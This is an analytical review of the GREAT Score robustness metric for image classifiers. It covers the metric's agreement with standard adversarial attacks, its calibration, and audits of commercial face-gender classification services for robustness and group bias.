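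Having two people check a random sample of 200 images costs £10, however many images the tester has sent. If they reject 20, the estimated share of bad images is 10%, give or take about 4 percentage points. Sending more unchecked images to the API doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so after the first thousand or so queries, the next few pounds are often better spent on checking. An attack that makes small pixel changes to photographs with known labels avoids most of this checking, and the saving offsets part of its higher query costs.

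## Do the scores agree with standard attacks?

GREAT Score would still be useful without a guarantee if it ranked classifiers in the same order as a strong attack. It takes seconds where AutoAttack takes hours, so a tester could use it to find the most robust of several models. Li and colleagues report a high correlation with RobustBench across 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers and five ImageNet classifiers, but most of the agreement on CIFAR-10 comes from a calibration step that a tester can't carry out through an API.

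### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Li and colleagues ranked the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers in three ways. The first ranking used GREAT Scores computed on 500 images generated by StyleGAN2. The second used RobustBench's figures for robust accuracy on real test photographs, measured with AutoAttack limited to an L2 change of 0.5. The third used robust accuracy on the 500 generated images, measured with AutoAttack under the same limit.

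To compare two rankings they used the Spearman correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between classifier $i$'s places in the two rankings, and there are $n$ classifiers without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.66 between GREAT Score and RobustBench, but only 0.37 between GREAT Score and AutoAttack on the generated images. The second correlation is the more direct test because both methods used the same images. With 17 classifiers, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.37, positive or negative, about 15% of the time.

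The published scores for the generated images give slightly lower correlations, 0.62 and 0.32. The reported 0.66 matches the correlation for the scores that Li and colleagues obtained on 500 real test photographs. Real photographs hardly improve the result, which suggests that the generator isn't the main reason for the disagreement.

Augustin2020 has the second-highest GREAT Score on photographs but ranks only 13th of the 17 classifiers on RobustBench. Without it, the correlation on photographs would rise from 0.66 to 0.82. A tester with a single unknown API can't tell whether the API's classifier is another such exception.

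AutoAttack's own rankings on the two sets of images also differ, with a correlation of 0.73. Gowal_extra, for example, is second on photographs and 11th on generated images. Training data may be part of the reason. The five classifiers with the highest robust accuracy on generated images were all trained on generated images. Three others were trained on extra images from outside CIFAR-10, and their robust accuracy was only 5 to 7 percentage points higher on generated images than on photographs. For the remaining classifiers, the difference was 10 to 14 points. A test with generated images might favour some training methods over others.

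### Calibrating to attack results

Li and colleagues improved the agreement by adjusting how the classifiers' logits become confidences. The calibration works as follows:

1. Run the CW attack on each generated image for each classifier, and record the size of the change it needs.
2. Choose an output layer, such as sigmoid or softmax, and apply it to every classifier's logits.
3. Try temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.00001, and compute all the GREAT Scores at each one.
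4. Keep the temperature at which the ranking by GREAT Score agrees best with the ranking by CW results.

All the classifiers share the same temperature. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the CW attack looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\max\Big\{f_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(x+\delta),\;0\Big\}$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive as long as the classifier still labels the image correctly, and the weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

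Li and colleagues tried four output layers. These are the best correlations they report for each:

| Output layer | Correlation with RobustBench | Correlation with AutoAttack on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with temperature | −0.50 | −0.53 |
| Sigmoid with temperature | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Softmax, then sigmoid with temperature | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Sigmoid, then softmax with temperature | 0.90 | 0.69 |

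The choice of output layer affects the correlation with RobustBench far more than the temperature does. Adjusting the temperature of the original sigmoid raised the correlation only from 0.66 to 0.71. With softmax, the more robust classifiers tended to get lower scores.

The fourth design probably works better because it enlarges small margins. If sigmoid gives two classes confidences of 0.60 and 0.50, the margin is 0.10. Softmax at a temperature of 0.02 then turns these into 0.993 and 0.007, a margin of 0.99. With sigmoid alone, a classifier whose logits are all large and positive gets small margins even if it is robust, and the softmax step largely corrects this.

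The stretching also moves the score towards plain accuracy, as a low temperature does. The nine highest calibrated scores are between 1.199 and 1.216 (96% to 97% of the maximum), close enough that another 500 images could easily change their order.

Calibration removes much of the method's advantage for testing APIs. The CW attack needs gradients, and the sigmoid-first designs need the original logits, which a tester can't recover from softmax confidences. With only those confidences, the tester could apply just the first and third designs in the table, and both had negative correlations. Calibrating on open models wouldn't solve this, because the tester still couldn't apply the fourth design to the API.

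### Fitting and testing on the same classifiers

Li and colleagues chose the temperature using the same 17 classifiers on which they report the result. They also picked the fourth design because it gave the best result, citing its correlations with RobustBench and AutoAttack. The 0.90 is therefore the best of four attempts and may be partly luck.

The temperature search maximised agreement with the CW attack, not with RobustBench. The correlation between calibrated scores and CW results, calculated from the published averages, is 0.77, up from 0.38 before calibration. The calibrated scores thus agree better with RobustBench than with the CW results they were fitted to. This is hard to explain by overfitting of the temperature alone, and the choice of design is a bigger concern.

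Even without any selection, 17 classifiers are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.73 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.90. This assumes the classifiers are independent, but 11 of them come from four papers, and models from the same paper often share training methods. A better test would be to choose the design and temperature using classifiers from some papers, then rank classifiers from others. Neither Li and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues report such a test.

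### Five classifiers on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Li and colleagues compared five classifiers, using plain softmax without calibration:

| Classifier | GREAT Score | AutoAttack on generated images | Robust accuracy on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans1 | 0.504 | 30.4% | 38.14% |
| Trans2 | 0.443 | 25.8% | 34.96% |
| LIBRARY | 0.449 | 30.6% | 29.22% |
| Fast | 0.273 | 19.2% | 26.24% |
| Trans3 | 0.275 | 19.6% | 25.32% |

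The GREAT Score ranking swaps the second and third classifiers and the fourth and fifth. Each of these four is one place off, so $\sum d_i^2 = 4$ and the correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

The paper's text also gives 0.8, but the table's caption gives 0.9. The text gives a correlation of 0.6 between AutoAttack on generated images and RobustBench, while the caption gives 0.872. The table's values again match the text. The correlation between GREAT Score and AutoAttack on the generated images, which the paper doesn't report here, is 0.9.

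Eight of the 120 possible orders of five classifiers have a correlation of at least 0.8 with RobustBench, so a random ranking would do as well about 7% of the time. But the two swaps depend on differences of 0.006 and 0.002 in GREAT Score, far smaller than the sampling error with 500 images, so another sample might have given a perfect ranking or a worse one.

The comparison also mixes two measures of pixel change. GREAT Score concerns L2 changes, but RobustBench had no L2 list for ImageNet, so Li and colleagues used its L∞ list, which lets each colour value change by up to 4/255. If every value in a 224-by-224 image changes by that much, the L2 size of the change is about 6.1, nearly five times the highest possible GREAT Score. The two measures may still rank classifiers alike, but that wouldn't show that GREAT Score measures L2 robustness.

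### Accuracy on ordinary photographs does almost as well

GREAT Score counts every wrong answer as zero, so it depends partly on accuracy. More accurate classifiers in this group might also be more robust, as Buzhinsky and colleagues found for latent changes. Before crediting the margins for any agreement with standard attacks, a tester should therefore check how well accuracy alone ranks the same classifiers.

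Croce and colleagues list each model's accuracy on unaltered test photographs, known as clean accuracy, next to its robust accuracy. Calculated from those figures and from Li and colleagues' tables, the correlations for the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers are:

| Way of ranking | Correlation with RobustBench | Correlation with AutoAttack on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score on generated images | 0.62 | 0.32 |
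| GREAT Score on photographs | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Clean accuracy | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Average change needed by the CW attack | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Calibrated GREAT Score | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Clean accuracy agrees with the attacks better than the uncalibrated score does in both columns, and it requires only predicted labels. It comes close to the calibrated score on RobustBench, but not on the generated images. On ImageNet, it ranks the five classifiers perfectly, while GREAT Score reached 0.8.

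Clean accuracy also correlates with RobustBench beyond the models that Li and colleagues used. Adding the three newer robust models on the L2 list raises the correlation to 0.91, and it is also 0.91 across all 29 robust ImageNet models that Croce and colleagues list. Among classifiers that have all had some form of robust training, those that do better on one measure tend to do better on the others.

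A partial correlation estimates how well two rankings agree after allowing for a third. After allowing for clean accuracy, the correlation with RobustBench is about −0.2 for the uncalibrated score on photographs and about 0.7 for the calibrated score. The uncalibrated margins therefore don't seem to add anything useful to clean accuracy. The calibrated score seems to, but the choice of design may have inflated its correlation, and someone testing a model through an API can't compute that score.

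#### What an ordinary classifier would show

Clean accuracy does not measure robustness. Croce and colleagues also list an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Adding it to the 17 lowers clean accuracy's correlation with RobustBench from 0.86 to 0.60. On ImageNet, adding the ordinary ResNet-50 lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.14.

Ordinary networks are therefore the best test of whether GREAT Score measures more than clean accuracy, but Li and colleagues excluded them by requiring a robust accuracy above zero. The correlation between GREAT Score on photographs and RobustBench would rise from 0.66 to 0.72 if GREAT Score correctly ranked the ordinary CIFAR-10 network last, and fall to 0.40 if it ranked that network first. Ordinary training often produces very confident classifiers, so the network could plausibly score high. A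 tester with access to open models could settle this with 500 generated images. The answer matters for audits of commercial services, because their classifiers may have had no adversarial training.

### GF-Score's self-calibration

To calibrate GREAT Score without running any attacks, Shah and colleagues chose the temperature at which its ranking of the classifiers agreed best with the ranking by clean accuracy. They searched from 0.01 to 10 in steps of 0.1, then in steps of 0.001 around the best temperature. They chose 2.70 for CIFAR-10 and 0.10 for ImageNet. They reused the saved logits, so the classifiers didn't have to process the images again.

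They report that this raised the correlation with RobustBench from 0.66 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.90 to 1.00 on ImageNet. But clean accuracy alone has a correlation of 0.86 and 1.00 with RobustBench on the same models. On ImageNet, clean accuracy and robust accuracy rank the models identically, so fitting the scores to one also fitted them to the other, and the perfect correlation is almost no evidence that GREAT Score measures robustness.

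The CIFAR-10 result also doesn't match the paper's appendix. The calibrated scores there have a correlation of only 0.52 with RobustBench, down from 0.66 before calibration. Their correlation with clean accuracy, which the procedure is supposed to maximise, is 0.71, down from 0.83. The search range included temperatures very close to the original setting of 1, so a working search should have found a better temperature than 2.70. Either the appendix contains the wrong scores or the procedure differed from the paper's description. The uncalibrated CIFAR-10 figure and both ImageNet figures do match the appendix.

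Rony2019, for example, has the second-lowest robust accuracy of the 17 classifiers but the fourth-highest calibrated score, at 0.324.

The reasoning behind self-calibration is also doubtful. It relies on what Shah and colleagues call a well-established relationship, that more robust models within the same family of defences tend to have higher clean accuracy. They support this with a 2019 paper, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, which they cite elsewhere for a tension between the two. The relationship holds among these 17 classifiers but fails when ordinary networks are included, and Bunzel found that robust models were less accurate than ordinary ones of similar design. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may fail across very different architectures. If it does, calibration would push the scores towards the wrong order in the cases where a tester most needs a measure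 other than accuracy.

### Better generators gave better agreement

Li and colleagues also tested whether the generator's quality affects the ranking. They computed GREAT Scores for the CIFAR-10 classifiers with six generators (five GANs and the diffusion model DDPM) and compared each resulting ranking with RobustBench's. They measured quality by the Inception Score, which is high when a standard classifier assigns confident labels to individual images and the labels vary across the set. Generators with higher Inception Scores produced rankings closer to RobustBench's.

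That makes sense, because a poor generator produces more images that don't clearly show their class. It also supports the rule of using the GAN with the highest Inception Score, which testers can apply without any attack results. However, the Inception Score doesn't measure whether an image shows the class the tester asked for. A generator that drew perfect dogs when asked for cats could score well, but its images would ruin the ranking.

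Six generators are also too few to establish how strong the relationship is. A better generator could improve the uncalibrated score's correlation with RobustBench only to a limited extent, because the correlation is just 0.66 even on photographs.

### Are the measures complementary?

Li and colleagues argue that GREAT Score and AutoAttack don't have to match, because GREAT Score measures margins while AutoAttack measures accuracy at a fixed attack size. They call the two complementary and point out that AutoAttack's rankings aren't completely stable either. Its rankings on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs at L2 limits of 0.3 and 0.7 had a correlation of 0.95. On ImageNet, rankings from samples of 10,000 photographs had an average correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking.

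These variations are much smaller than the disagreement they are meant to explain. AutoAttack's ranking changed more between photographs and generated images, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two rankings. But that change can't explain why GREAT Score and AutoAttack had a correlation of only 0.37 when both used the generated images. Sampling error could be part of the reason, since 13 of the 17 classifiers had robust accuracies between 84.6% and 90.6% on those images, and each figure could be off by about 3 points.

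GREAT Score is supposed to reflect the average minimal perturbation, and a ranking by averages can differ from a ranking by robust accuracy. The closest match among the published attack results is therefore the average perturbation that the CW attack needed. The uncalibrated score agrees poorly with this too, with a correlation of 0.38, slightly below clean accuracy's 0.44.

Two measures could also complement each other if each predicted something useful that the other missed. For instance, GREAT Score might predict which classifiers make fewer mistakes on new photographs. Li and colleagues don't test this, and low agreement with AutoAttack isn't evidence for it.

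### What a fair reference ranking would need

A score and an attack can also disagree because the attack overestimates a model's robustness. RobustBench aims to report the best known robust accuracy for each model, and treats AutoAttack and attacks designed for a particular defence as complementary. For example, one entry on its L∞ list for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack, but attack images made on the model it was built from lowered this to 64.20%. With the lower figure, it ranks 17th instead of fourth among the models that Croce and colleagues list.

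To address this problem, Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench, a system for testing attacks. They ran 102 attack implementations on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with the same limit on forward and backward passes for each attack. AttackBench records the best change that an attack finds during its run, whereas many attack libraries return the last one. It then combines the results into a curve showing the lowest robust accuracy that any attack achieved at each size of change. An attack's optimality score measures how close its own curve comes to this one, and a score of 1 means that the attack matched the best-known result at every size.

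The same idea can produce a reference for ranking classifiers. Suppose one attack fools a classifier with changes of 0.4 on the first image and 0.9 on the second, while another does so with changes of 0.6 and 0.5. The reference takes the smaller change for each image, 0.4 and 0.5, which average 0.45. The two attacks alone average 0.65 and 0.55. The reference is still an upper limit on the average minimal perturbation, but a tighter one than either attack gives.

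Using the whole curve also avoids the need to choose an attack size. Cinà and colleagues note that an attack may do well at one size and poorly at others. If the attacks eventually fool the classifier on every image, the area under the curve of robust accuracy against L2 size equals the average L2 change needed to fool it. A tester could therefore get both a figure like RobustBench's and this average from the same set of attacks. The set should include some attacks that none of the classifiers trained on. The classifier Rony2019, for example, comes from the same paper as DDN, one of the strongest attacks in AttackBench, and might look more robust than it is if DDN were the only attack.

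#### Weak attacks and narrow groups of models

In a much larger group of models, the robustness ranking depended on the choice of attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities, including three kinds of robustness. It measured adversarial robustness with two simple gradient attacks, one with a single step and one with ten. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking under AutoAttack.

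The simple attacks and AutoAttack gave the most clearly different results for networks trained with a longer recipe that wasn't designed to resist attacks. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 of these networks with ordinarily trained versions. Under the simple attacks, the ordinary versions kept an average of 12% of their accuracy, and the networks trained with the longer recipe kept 47%. Under AutoAttack, the averages were 3% and 5%. A score that agreed with the simple attacks would have greatly overstated the robustness of the networks trained with the longer recipe.

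AutoAttack, by contrast, is too strong to distinguish well between ordinary classifiers. It reduced nearly all the models without adversarial training to an accuracy below 10%, which is partly why Hesse and colleagues preferred the simple attacks. Measuring the smallest change that makes a classifier get each image wrong would also avoid this problem, because two classifiers that both fail completely at one size of change may still fail at different smaller sizes. For commercial classifiers without adversarial training, this measure would be a more informative reference than robust accuracy at 0.5.

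The choice of classifiers can also create or remove a correlation. Across all 326 classifiers, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to either corruptions such as blur or new kinds of image such as sketches. In a smaller group like the one used in earlier research, they found both correlations, at 0.65 and 0.69. Adversarial robustness was negatively correlated with the other two kinds of robustness among convolutional networks, but positively correlated with them among transformers, a newer type of network.

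The 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers are a much narrower group, since all were trained for robustness and none is newer than 2021. A fair comparison would add ordinary networks and newer designs, and report the correlation for clean accuracy alongside the one for GREAT Score. It would also need separate references for pixel attacks and natural changes.

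## Audits of face-analysis services

GREAT Score would be most useful for commercial services, because outsiders can't run the full AutoAttack on them. Li and colleagues tried it on six services that classify a face's gender: BetaFace, Inferdo, ARSA-Technology, DeepFace, Baidu and Luxand. Each returns one probability for "male" and one for "female".

### The six-service audit

The faces came from InterFaceGAN, a method for steering an existing face generator that Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. For an attribute such as eyeglasses, a simple classifier learns a flat boundary in the latent space, with glasses on one side and no glasses on the other. Moving a latent code $z$ across the boundary adds the glasses:

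$$z_{\text{edit}} = z + \alpha\, n$$

Here $n$ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, and $\alpha$ is how far the code moves. The audit then had four steps:

1. Li and colleagues generated 500 faces in each of four groups: old, young, with eyeglasses and without eyeglasses.
2. Another classifier, FAN, labelled each face male or female.
3. They uploaded the faces to every service, which took 2,000 queries per service.
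4. They computed a GREAT Score for each group from the returned probabilities.

| Service | Total | Without eyeglasses | With eyeglasses | Old | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 1.048 | 1.134 | 0.931 | 1.097 | 1.029 |
| ARSA-Technology | 0.953 | 1.082 | 0.739 | 1.033 | 0.958 |
| Luxand | 0.944 | 1.010 | 0.673 | 1.091 | 0.912 |
| DeepFace | 0.872 | 0.969 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.774 |
| BetaFace | 0.783 | 0.973 | 0.547 | 0.950 | 0.662 |
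| Inferdo | 0.580 | 0.669 | 0.458 | 0.707 | 0.487 |

Each total is the average of the four group scores, except Luxand's, which is given as 0.944 although its groups average 0.922. Luxand ranks third with either value. The discrepancy could come from two swapped digits in its eyeglasses score, since 0.763 instead of 0.673 would give exactly 0.944.

### What a total means

With two classes whose probabilities add up to 1, a confidence of $p$ in the correct label gives a margin of $2p - 1$. If a service makes no mistakes, its average confidence in the correct label is therefore

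$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{GREAT Score}}{1.2533}\right)$$

This is about 92% for Baidu and 73% for Inferdo.

The same totals could also come from services that make many mistakes. Baidu would score 1.048 if it were completely confident about every face and wrong about 16% of them. A customer would probably want to know the error rate first, but can't work it out from the total.

### Comparing vendors and comparing groups

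The gap between Baidu and Inferdo may only reflect how each company scales its confidences. If Baidu gave every face a confidence of 92%, a temperature of about 2.4 would lower that to Inferdo's 73% without changing any predicted labels. The ranking of the six vendors is therefore weak evidence of which is hardest to fool.

Confidence scores also change when a company updates its service. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) sent the same data to commercial services repeatedly between 2020 and 2022. On one set of spoken digits, the confidence of Microsoft's speech service rose by 31.7% between 2020 and 2021, while its accuracy fell by 1.5%. That update would probably have improved the service's margin score.

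Comparing groups within one service is safer, because the same scaling presumably applies to every face, but it can still mislead, because the scaling can change which group has the higher average margin. Suppose a service is correct about two old faces with confidences of 99.8% and 55%, and about two young faces with 88% each. The young faces have the higher average margin, 0.76 against 0.55. If the scores are rescaled with a temperature of 4, the old faces have the higher average, 0.34 against 0.24.

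All six services scored lower on faces with eyeglasses, by between 0.203 (Baidu) and 0.426 (BetaFace). By Hoeffding's inequality, sampling error could produce a gap of about 0.11 between two groups of 500, so chance doesn't explain these gaps. It could explain the age gaps for Baidu (0.068) and ARSA-Technology (0.075). Li and colleagues describe a large age gap for BetaFace, Inferdo and DeepFace and similar scores across age groups for the other three, but Luxand's age gap of 0.179 is much closer to DeepFace's 0.205 than to Baidu's.

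### The Square Attack check

To verify the scores, Li and colleagues ran Square Attack on DeepFace with up to 100 queries per image and a size limit of 2:

| Group | GREAT Score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.979 | 84.4% |
| Without eyeglasses | 0.969 | 89.0% |
| Young | 0.774 | 72.6% |
| With eyeglasses | 0.763 | 65.8% |

Both the score and the attack rank old faces above young ones, and faces without glasses above faces with them. Two unrelated measures would match on both pairs a quarter of the time. When all four groups are ranked together, the top two are in opposite order under the score and the attack, but their scores differ by only 0.010, far less than the sampling error.

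A bigger problem is that the paper's section on the audit doesn't report clean accuracy. Suppose DeepFace correctly classified 70% of unaltered faces with glasses and 93% of those without. The attack would have fooled it on only about 4% of the images in each group, and mistakes on unaltered faces would account for nearly all of the difference in robust accuracy between the groups. GREAT Score counts those mistakes as zeros, so the two measures would agree even if margins were unrelated to whether attacks succeed.

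Such large differences in clean accuracy are plausible. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers, including DeepFace and FairFace, on faces generated by Stable Diffusion. On one version's images of Black women, DeepFace was right 32.5% of the time. FairFace was right at least 95.5% of the time for women of every racial group, so the faces were probably clear enough to classify.

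The attack was also weak, with only 2% of the queries that AutoAttack would allow. DeepFace is also available as open source, so a tester could run a gradient attack on a local copy, which would test robustness much better.

### Label errors and attributes that change together

FAN's labels may be wrong more often for some groups than for others. When a label is wrong, a confident, correct reply scores zero. If glasses made FAN mislabel an extra 10% of faces, every service that classified those faces correctly would lose about 10% of its score.

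Baidu's score is 18% lower with glasses than without, and BetaFace's is 44% lower. All the services were scored against the same labels, so label errors alone can't easily explain BetaFace's drop, unless Baidu makes the same mistakes as FAN. Label errors could explain much of Baidu's drop. Having two people check 100 faces from each group would have settled most of this.

The edit may also have changed more than the glasses. Shen and colleagues found that eyeglasses, age and gender are correlated in the generated faces, because the older people in the training photographs were more often men and more often wore glasses. In the latent space, the cosine between the eyeglasses direction and the male direction is 0.52, so moving a code 3 units towards glasses also moves it about 1.6 units towards "male". A typical woman's code is only about 0.8 units from the gender boundary, so the edit could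 produce a face whose gender people would find hard to judge, and for which a low margin would be appropriate.

Shen and colleagues' remedy is to remove the part of the eyeglasses direction $n_1$ that points along the gender direction $n_2$:

$$n_1 - (n_1^{\mathsf T} n_2)\, n_2$$

*An Assessment of GANs for Identity-related Applications* (2020) used an eyeglasses boundary corrected in this way. Li and colleagues don't mention a correction when they describe their audit.

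An earlier audit found the opposite effect of glasses. Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, generated 2,500 faces for each subgroup and sent them to two commercial services. Face++ got the gender wrong for 0.58% of faces with glasses and 3.40% of those without. For Microsoft's Azure, the rates were 0.47% and 2.36%. The two audits used different services and measures. Tan and colleagues also based their sampling on latent codes whose faces a classifier had assigned to the intended subgroup, which may have removed many ambiguous faces. Their labels came from classifiers too, so neither audit shows whether glasses themselves make gender classification harder.

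### Audits in which people checked the faces

McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, checked their face generator before auditing services from IBM and SightEngine. They set it to generate equal numbers of men and women from four broad racial groups, and five people labelled 400 of the faces. Most of the labellers disagreed with the intended gender for seven faces (1.75%).

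That rate is low, but it still matters when the services make few mistakes. The measured gender error was 8.26% for IBM and 2.84% for SightEngine. If the audit images had the same share of bad labels, those labels could account for about a fifth of IBM's errors and three fifths of SightEngine's.

The method also searches for failures by learning from each reply which kinds of face tend to cause mistakes and generating more of them. A second term in its objective rewards variety. The search found almost 50% more failures than random sampling with the same number of images. The published error rates seem to come from this search, so they may be higher than a random sample of faces would give.

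IBM's service also failed to detect a face in 16.9% of the images of Black people, compared with 3.96% for Northeast Asian people. Scoring only the faces a service detects would leave these failures out of an audit's results.

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) relied much more heavily on human raters. They generated 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each face on each attribute, and their answers replaced the generator's intended labels. Because a synthetic face has no gender identity, a gender classification counts as correct if it matches the gender people perceive.

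Balakrishnan and colleagues then removed faces that looked fake or fell between categories, which left 5,713 of the 8,000. The project needed about 520,000 ratings, including those for the faces used to find the latent directions. At 1.2 cents each, the ratings cost roughly $6,200.

On real portraits of members of parliament, two classifiers that the researchers had trained made most of their mistakes on dark-skinned women. On the matched generated faces, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age affected the error rate, while skin colour had almost no effect. Hair length was correlated with skin colour in the portraits, so a classifier that relied on hair could appear to be biased by skin colour.

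This is good evidence that auditors can blame the wrong attribute, but weaker evidence that skin colour doesn't matter. The generator often added beards when it lengthened men's hair, and earrings when it made dark-skinned men look female. Nobody had rated the earrings. If they helped the classifiers recognise dark-skinned women, they could have hidden a real effect of skin colour. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) had already tested a smile classifier by editing generated faces. Balakrishnan and colleagues object that this kind of test assumes the generator changes one attribute at a time.

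They didn't test commercial services, partly because these can change unpredictably and other researchers couldn't repeat the test. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) took a similar approach to matching pairs of faces, with 555,000 human annotations, and also used public models. The audits with the most careful labels therefore provide little evidence about commercial services.

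### Privacy and access

Li and colleagues present synthetic faces as a way to audit a service without uploading photographs of real people. This helps because an auditor may have no right to send someone's photograph to six companies. Some privacy problems remain, because someone had to collect the celebrity photographs used to train the generator, and a generator can sometimes produce a face close to one it was trained on.

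Auditors also need permission to use the service. According to *Privacy in Responsible AI* (2025), any AWS customer can use Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, while Microsoft restricts some features of its Azure service. An outsider might not be able to repeat Tan and colleagues' test today.

Access to these services matters because researchers use their output as data. *Invisible in Search?* (2025), for instance, used Rekognition to label the gender, age and expression of people in Google's image results for Holocaust victims. Errors that differ between groups would carry over into such findings.

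### Tests that start from photographs

Most earlier tests of cloud image services altered photographs whose content was already known, which avoids most of the labelling problems. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) reported in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* that random specks at an average density of 14.25% were enough to change the service's labels, though people could still see what the pictures showed. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) found that rotating a picture could also change its labels. In both cases, cleaning up or straightening the image first mostly restored the original labels.

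*Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) tested the filters that five cloud companies sell for blocking violent, pornographic or political images. Simple changes, such as adding noise or altering brightness, got nearly all the images past the filters. These results are too old to describe the current services, but the tests are cheap enough to repeat.

A service's output format can limit what an auditor can conclude. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) examines tools that alter a person's photographs so that face-matching services won't recognise them. Tests of these tools usually set the matching threshold so that 1% of pairs of different people are wrongly matched. On Rekognition, no pair of different people scored above 10, so no single threshold gave 1%. The paper reports a range instead.

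### Models that answer in words

Multimodal models such as GPT and Gemini accept a picture and reply in text, so an auditor may get a label without a confidence. The auditor can get a rough substitute by asking the same question ten times and counting the answers. But the counts depend on how much randomness the provider allows in the replies, so they have the same weakness as confidences with an unknown temperature.

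The wording of the question also matters. *Beyond Content* (2025) asked three models for the gender of the people in an image, allowing the answers "male", "female" and "neither". It accepted an answer only if two models agreed, and labelled the rest "neither". The purpose was to label images, but an auditor who excluded the "neither" cases would lose many of the hardest faces.

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four open models on generated pictures of people at work whose gender was impossible to see. A person checked every picture before the test. As a control, the researchers also asked the multiple-choice question without a picture. If a model answers "female" for a nurse without a picture, the same answer with a picture isn't evidence that it based its answer on the face.

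Models may also refuse to answer. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), GPT and Gemini refused over 90% of requests to compare the sexual orientation of people in pictures. When asked for edited versions of faces instead, GPT still refused 17% to 30% of requests after five tries, depending on the dataset, while Gemini almost never refused. GPT's refusals also varied from one try to the next.

How an auditor counts refusals can change the result. If a model refuses to classify 30 of 100 faces and is right about 63 of the other 70, its accuracy is 90% on the faces it classified and 63% on all of them. Both figures are useful, but a comparison between models has to use the same one for every model.

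### What an audit report should record

Another auditor should be able to tell whether a different result comes from the service or from the test. The table compares what that requires with the main text of the GREAT Score paper:

| What to record | What the six-service audit gives |
|---|---|
| Service, version and date of the queries | Names of the services |
| Generator, edit settings, prompts or seeds | InterFaceGAN and its training data |
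| Source of the labels and any human check | FAN's labels, with no human check |
| Output format and any conversion | Probabilities for male and female |
| Faces not detected, errors and refusals | Nothing |
| Clean accuracy for each group | Nothing |
| Images and queries | 500 images per group, and up to 100 queries per image for the attack |

An audit must record when its tests were run, because services change without much notice. Chen, Jin and colleagues found that performance shifted in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset they tested. Google's image-labelling service became 1% less accurate on one set of photographs and 3.7% more accurate on another. A service's answers can also change without much effect on its overall accuracy. Microsoft's service for recognising facial emotions changed about 3% of its answers on one dataset, with almost no change in accuracy.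 *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) reports that providers don't adequately tell developers how these services evolve. If a provider doesn't publish a version number, an auditor can send the same hundred images at the start and end of the audit and compare the replies.

An audit should report the sample size for each result, not just one for the whole audit. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* does this well. Its main results use 1,000 images per target, but its tests of commercial services use only 99 to 300, and it calculates each margin of error from the sample size for that result.

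Seeds and prompts may not be enough to recreate the images, because a new version of the generator can turn the same seed into a different face. It is safer to publish the images themselves, along with the human labels and the service's raw output. This is easier with synthetic faces than with photographs, since they show no real people whose consent the auditor would need.
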